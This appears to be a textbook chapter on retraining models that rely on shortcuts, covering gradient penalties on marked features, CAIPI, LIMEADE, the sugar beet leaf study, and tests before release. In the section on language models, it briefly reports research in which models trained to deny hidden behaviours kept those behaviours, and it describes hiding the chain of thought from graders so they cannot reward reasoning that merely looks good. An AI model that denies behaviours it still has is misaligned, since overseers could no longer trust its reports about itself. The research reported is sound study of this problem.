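The first line is the usual penalty for wrong answers. yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to that class. The second line penalises wrong reasons. Aₙⱼ is 1 if someone has marked feature j as irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise. The ∂ term is the gradient of the model's log probabilities, so the loss grows when the model is sensitive to a marked feature. The third line keeps the network's weights θ small. In the horse example, the gradient of the score with respect to the tag is b, so penalising its square is the same as adding λb². *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation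 of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) classifies this method as a form of explanatory interactive learning in which the marks come from the user.

Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by checking accuracy on cases held back from training, but that doesn't work if those cases contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two lines are about the same size. If λ₁ is much too large, the network ignores the answers and does no better than guessing.

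A network trained on handwritten digits with a grey patch that gave away the answer got 55% of the test digits right when the patches were random. The same kind of network got 96% on ordinary digits, and adding the penalty during training brought accuracy back to about that level. In a set of artificial images where two rules always agreed, about 1,000 marked examples (5% of the data) made the network switch rules, and 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them.

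A gradient only describes what happens close to the cases in the data, however. The postcode flag is either 0 or 1 in every application, but a network treats it as an ordinary number t and could learn to deduct

25 × (3t² − 2t³)

points. This curve is flat at 0 and at 1, so its gradient is zero for every real applicant, and so is the penalty. A flag still costs 25 points. CAIPI's approach would catch this, because the training data would then contain the same application with and without the flag, both with the same answer.

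Ross and colleagues also proposed a procedure for when nobody knows which reason is wrong. The developer trains a network, marks whatever it relied on most as irrelevant and trains another. After repeating this, the developer shows the different networks to an expert. On the digits, the second network recovered the lost accuracy without anyone pointing out the patch. By the last round, some answers relied on the patches again, so the expert can't just choose the latest network.

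### Advice about what a feature means

CAIPI and the gradient penalty let a person say that a feature shouldn't matter, while *LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) lets the person say that a feature counts for or against an answer. In one example, a classifier mistakes a skier for a skateboarder. The user looks at the explanation and marks the patch of the photograph that contains the skis as a sign against "skateboard". The program finds the 50 photographs with the most similar patches, adds them to the training data as "not skateboard" and retrains the classifier.

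Lee and colleagues compared this advice with labelling more pictures, using 20 classifiers for objects such as giraffes and forks. Software simulated the advice, using outlines of the objects that came with the photographs. Each classifier began with two labelled pictures and was right 66.8% of the time on average. Two more labelled pictures added 8.21 percentage points, and giving advice on those two pictures added 9.33. When the classifiers started with ten labelled pictures, advice added 0.63 points and labelling more pictures added 0.88. Advice therefore seems most useful with very few examples, which is when a model is most likely to have picked up an accidental cue.

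They also built the method into a website that recommends research papers, and 21 people tried it. All 21 felt more in control with it, and 17 trusted it more. But in a simulation based on the site's records, the advice did not improve the recommendations significantly more than a similar number of ratings did, so a feeling of control is weak evidence that the corrections worked.

This form of advice would work poorly for the lender, because an officer who thinks the flag is irrelevant can only mark it as a sign for or against approval. Marking it as a sign for approval would add flagged applicants labelled "approve" to the training data, and the network might learn to prefer them.

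### Correcting a concept

The CV model that estimates experience and leadership before it makes a recommendation is easier to correct. Neil's total was 2.9, and an interview requires 3. If a recruiter raises his leadership estimate from 0.40 to 0.80, his total rises to 3.7 and he gets the interview.

Correcting Neil's leadership score fixes only his case. The network that reads CVs hasn't changed, so it will probably underrate the next person who describes their leadership in the same way. The employer has to store Neil's CV with the corrected score and later retrain the network on it and others like it. The employer should also ask recruiters to check some scores for people they don't want to interview. If recruiters only correct the scores of people they would like to see, nearly all the corrections will raise scores, and the retrained network will overrate leadership in general.

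### Diseased leaves on a telltale gel

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) give a fuller example from plant research in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. They trained a network to recognise sugar beet leaves infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. They cut small discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar, a nutrient gel, and took hyperspectral images, which record reflected light at many wavelengths. The network averaged 99% accuracy across the two classes. This was suspicious, because only about half of the infected discs had visible spots.

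The researchers made heat maps and grouped similar ones. The network relied on the leaf when classifying healthy discs but on the agar when classifying infected ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected discs reflected light differently.

A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction, so the team could mark it in every image without asking her about each one. They then retrained the network with Ross and colleagues' penalty, applied to a late layer instead of to the pixels. The new heat maps highlighted the leaf and often the spots on it.

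The researchers had no images without the telltale agar, so they tested both versions of the network on images in which they had painted over the background.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background filled with its own average value | 81% | 87% |
| Background filled with the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

With two classes, 50% is no better than guessing. The last row is good evidence that the correction changed how the network decides. However, the painted backgrounds may have confused the network in other ways, and the result depends on what the researchers painted. A developer who looked only at the first row, the original images, would have concluded that the correction had made the network worse.

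The correction didn't fully work for a second network, which used ordinary colour photographs. The network still used the background to some extent at every setting of the penalty. Schramowski and colleagues explain that the first network mainly used wavelengths that a normal camera doesn't record. Without them, the second network had less information about the leaf. A camera that records those wavelengths would probably improve the second network more than further corrections would.

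### Corrections to language models

Developers retrain language models mainly in two ways. They can give the model examples of good replies and adjust its weights to make those replies more probable. Or they can use preference training, in which people or other models compare two replies to the same prompt. A common version first trains a reward model, which gives each reply a score r, so that

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

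The predicted probability is 73% if A scores one point more than B, and 95% if A scores three points more. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score highly.

Suppose a recruiter compares two replies about Neil's CV. One rejects him because six years of experience is too little, and the other recommends an interview because six years is enough. The recruiter prefers the second. Because the replies differ in both the answer and the reason, training could teach the model that six years is enough, or only that recruiters like replies that recommend interviews. The replies don't mention Neil's name, so neither lesson would stop the model from treating Neil and Neila differently.

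The employer can apply CAIPI's approach to text. Once it has decided whether six years is enough, it adds each CV to the training data under both names, with the same answer. It needs many such pairs, with different names, jobs and levels of experience, or the model may learn only how to treat these two people.

Training a model to change what it says about itself can leave its behaviour unchanged. In 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to deny their hidden behaviours. The models kept those behaviours, and their denials didn't fully carry over to text outside the usual chat format. An employer who trained a model to say that it ignores names could end up with a model that says so but still takes names into account.

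### Whether the decisions change

Schramowski and colleagues also retrained a horse classifier after marking the source tag as irrelevant, and its new heat maps no longer highlighted the tag. But the training penalised the gradients that the maps display, so we would expect a clean map whether or not the tag still affected the answer. Cutting out the tag and running the classifier again would have been a better test.

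In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured explanations and decisions separately. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the right answer in 95% of the training images. They then trained networks with two kinds of correction.

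One kind altered the inputs. The most successful method also trained the network on copies of the images that showed only the clothing on a plain background. The other kind constrained the explanation, for example by penalising heat-map values outside the clothing. The researchers used exact outlines produced by software in place of human markings. They measured agreement with these outlines as

agreement = heat-map values on the clothing / all heat-map values

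and measured accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer went with the right answer. Altering the inputs raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Constraining the explanations raised agreement by up to 14 points but accuracy by at most 1.6.

They also tested the networks on the clothing alone and the shortcut alone. Training on altered inputs made the networks better at recognising clothing alone and less able to answer from the shortcut alone, at least for the corner square and the strongly matched backgrounds. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothing and so remains when the background is removed. The gains in agreement were clearest for explanation methods closely related to the one used in training. They were weaker for LIME and SHAP, which suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the kind of heat map used in training.

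Constraining explanations has worked in other experiments. Ross and colleagues got large gains in accuracy from it, and so did Schramowski and colleagues. The results may differ because the penalty in the newer experiments was sometimes up to a hundred times smaller than the loss for wrong answers, whereas Ross and colleagues recommend making the two similar in size. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that a stronger penalty hardly changed the explanations. It might still have changed the decisions, though.

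Another possible reason is that the penalty applied to the share of the heat map outside the clothing, not the amount. If the values add up to 60 on the clothing and 40 outside it, the share outside is 40%. Raising the total on the clothing to 360 lowers that share to 10%, but the network is still as sensitive to the background as before.

Another limit is that the images were artificial. The researchers also chose the strength of each correction by checking accuracy on images with the shortcut scrambled. A developer without such images couldn't do that, so all the gains may be somewhat overstated.

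For language models, the equivalent of constraining a heat map is rewarding a chain of thought for looking sensible. OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from the automated graders that score its models in training, so that they can't reward reasons that merely look good. The results on clothing pictures support this caution, but only by analogy. Hiding the chain of thought also prevents the graders from penalising bad reasons, so the developer has to correct the model's behaviour instead, for instance with pairs of CVs that differ only in the name.

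### How good people's corrections are

Most of these experiments used simulated corrections that were always right. In the horse example, a person might mark the horse as irrelevant by mistake, which would put the penalty on a instead of b. The best weights would then be a = 0 and b = 1, and a horse without a tag would score −1. Making the penalty small wouldn't help, because the classifier would still get every training picture right with these weights.

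Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested how well people correct a model's explanations and whether the order in which they see its mistakes matters. In two experiments, 713 people looked at blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly showed what the model had based its answer on. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face.

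In the first experiment, the box was in the right place in 60% of the 40 photographs. One group saw most of the mistakes early, another saw most of them late, and a third saw them evenly spread. The final boxes covered about 76% of the face on average in all three groups. The group that saw most of the mistakes early was slightly less likely to go along with wrong boxes on difficult pictures, with an average overlap of 19% compared with 24% in the other two groups. In the second experiment, participants did two sessions and believed that the model had been updated in between. The model's accuracy in the first session had no clear effect on how much they agreed with it in the second.

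The order of the mistakes therefore mattered little, but the quality of the corrections varied. In the first experiment, the final boxes covered 88% of the face in easy pictures and 62% in difficult ones. If a developer treated everything outside the boxes from the difficult pictures as irrelevant, training would penalise the network for using more than a third of the face. The model in these experiments was fictitious, so nobody retrained a system on the corrections.

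Other studies have found larger effects. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2021 study of anchoring by Nourani and colleagues, in which people who saw a system succeed early later relied on it too much and made more mistakes. Participants chose which cases to look at and couldn't correct the system, which may explain the difference. In a 2020 study by Honeycutt and colleagues, correcting a model lowered people's trust in it, but the order of its mistakes over several sessions had no effect on trust.

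A face is also much easier to judge than a loan. Everyone knows where the box around it should go, whereas two loan officers may disagree about whether a postcode should count. The lender can have two officers mark a sample of files independently, then use only the marks they agree on until someone has reviewed the others. It should also shuffle the files, which is easy and spreads out any effect of their order.

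### Checking the retrained system before release

The lender should test the retrained network on applications that were not used to retrain it or to choose λ₁. The most informative test is to remove or reverse the flag in each application and count how many recommendations change. If the old network changed its recommendation for 60 of 300 applications and the new one changes none, the correction has reduced the network's reliance on the flag. Because the test covers only 300 applications, the true rate of changed recommendations could still be as high as about 1%.

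The test has to cover every input that carries the same information as the flag. A network penalised during training for using the flag can switch to the applicant's phone prefix, which also indicates whether the postcode is flagged. Reversing only the flag would then leave the score unchanged. The tester should alter both together, and also compare real applicants with similar finances from flagged and unflagged postcodes. The passing result depends on the fault. If only last year's additions to the list were wrong, the older flags should still lower the score.

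A random sample may contain very few of the people the fault affected. If only 12 of the 300 live in the wrongly flagged postcodes, the network could get all 12 right and still fail on more than 20% of applicants from those postcodes. The lender therefore needs a separate, larger sample from those postcodes. It should also check applicants the flag never affected, because retraining may have made the network stricter or more lenient with them.

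The new network also has to do the rest of its job as well as the old one. Some loss of accuracy on ordinary cases is acceptable if that accuracy came from the shortcut, as with the leaves. To find out, the lender can check whether the new mistakes occur on applications where the flag used to give the right answer. If they are spread over all kinds of applications, the retraining has probably damaged something else. An employer that has retrained a language model should also test it on tasks unrelated to hiring and on prompts in formats that the training didn't use.

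Finally, a tester should rerun the case that led to the complaint. The applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 15 should now get the loan if the flag was wrong. Passing this test proves little if that file was in the new training data, since the network may have memorised it. The tester can also try incomes of 59 and 61. If the system is a language model, the tester should run each case several times, because its answers can vary. Retraining affects only new recommendations, so the lender also has to rerun the applications it has already refused in those postcodes.
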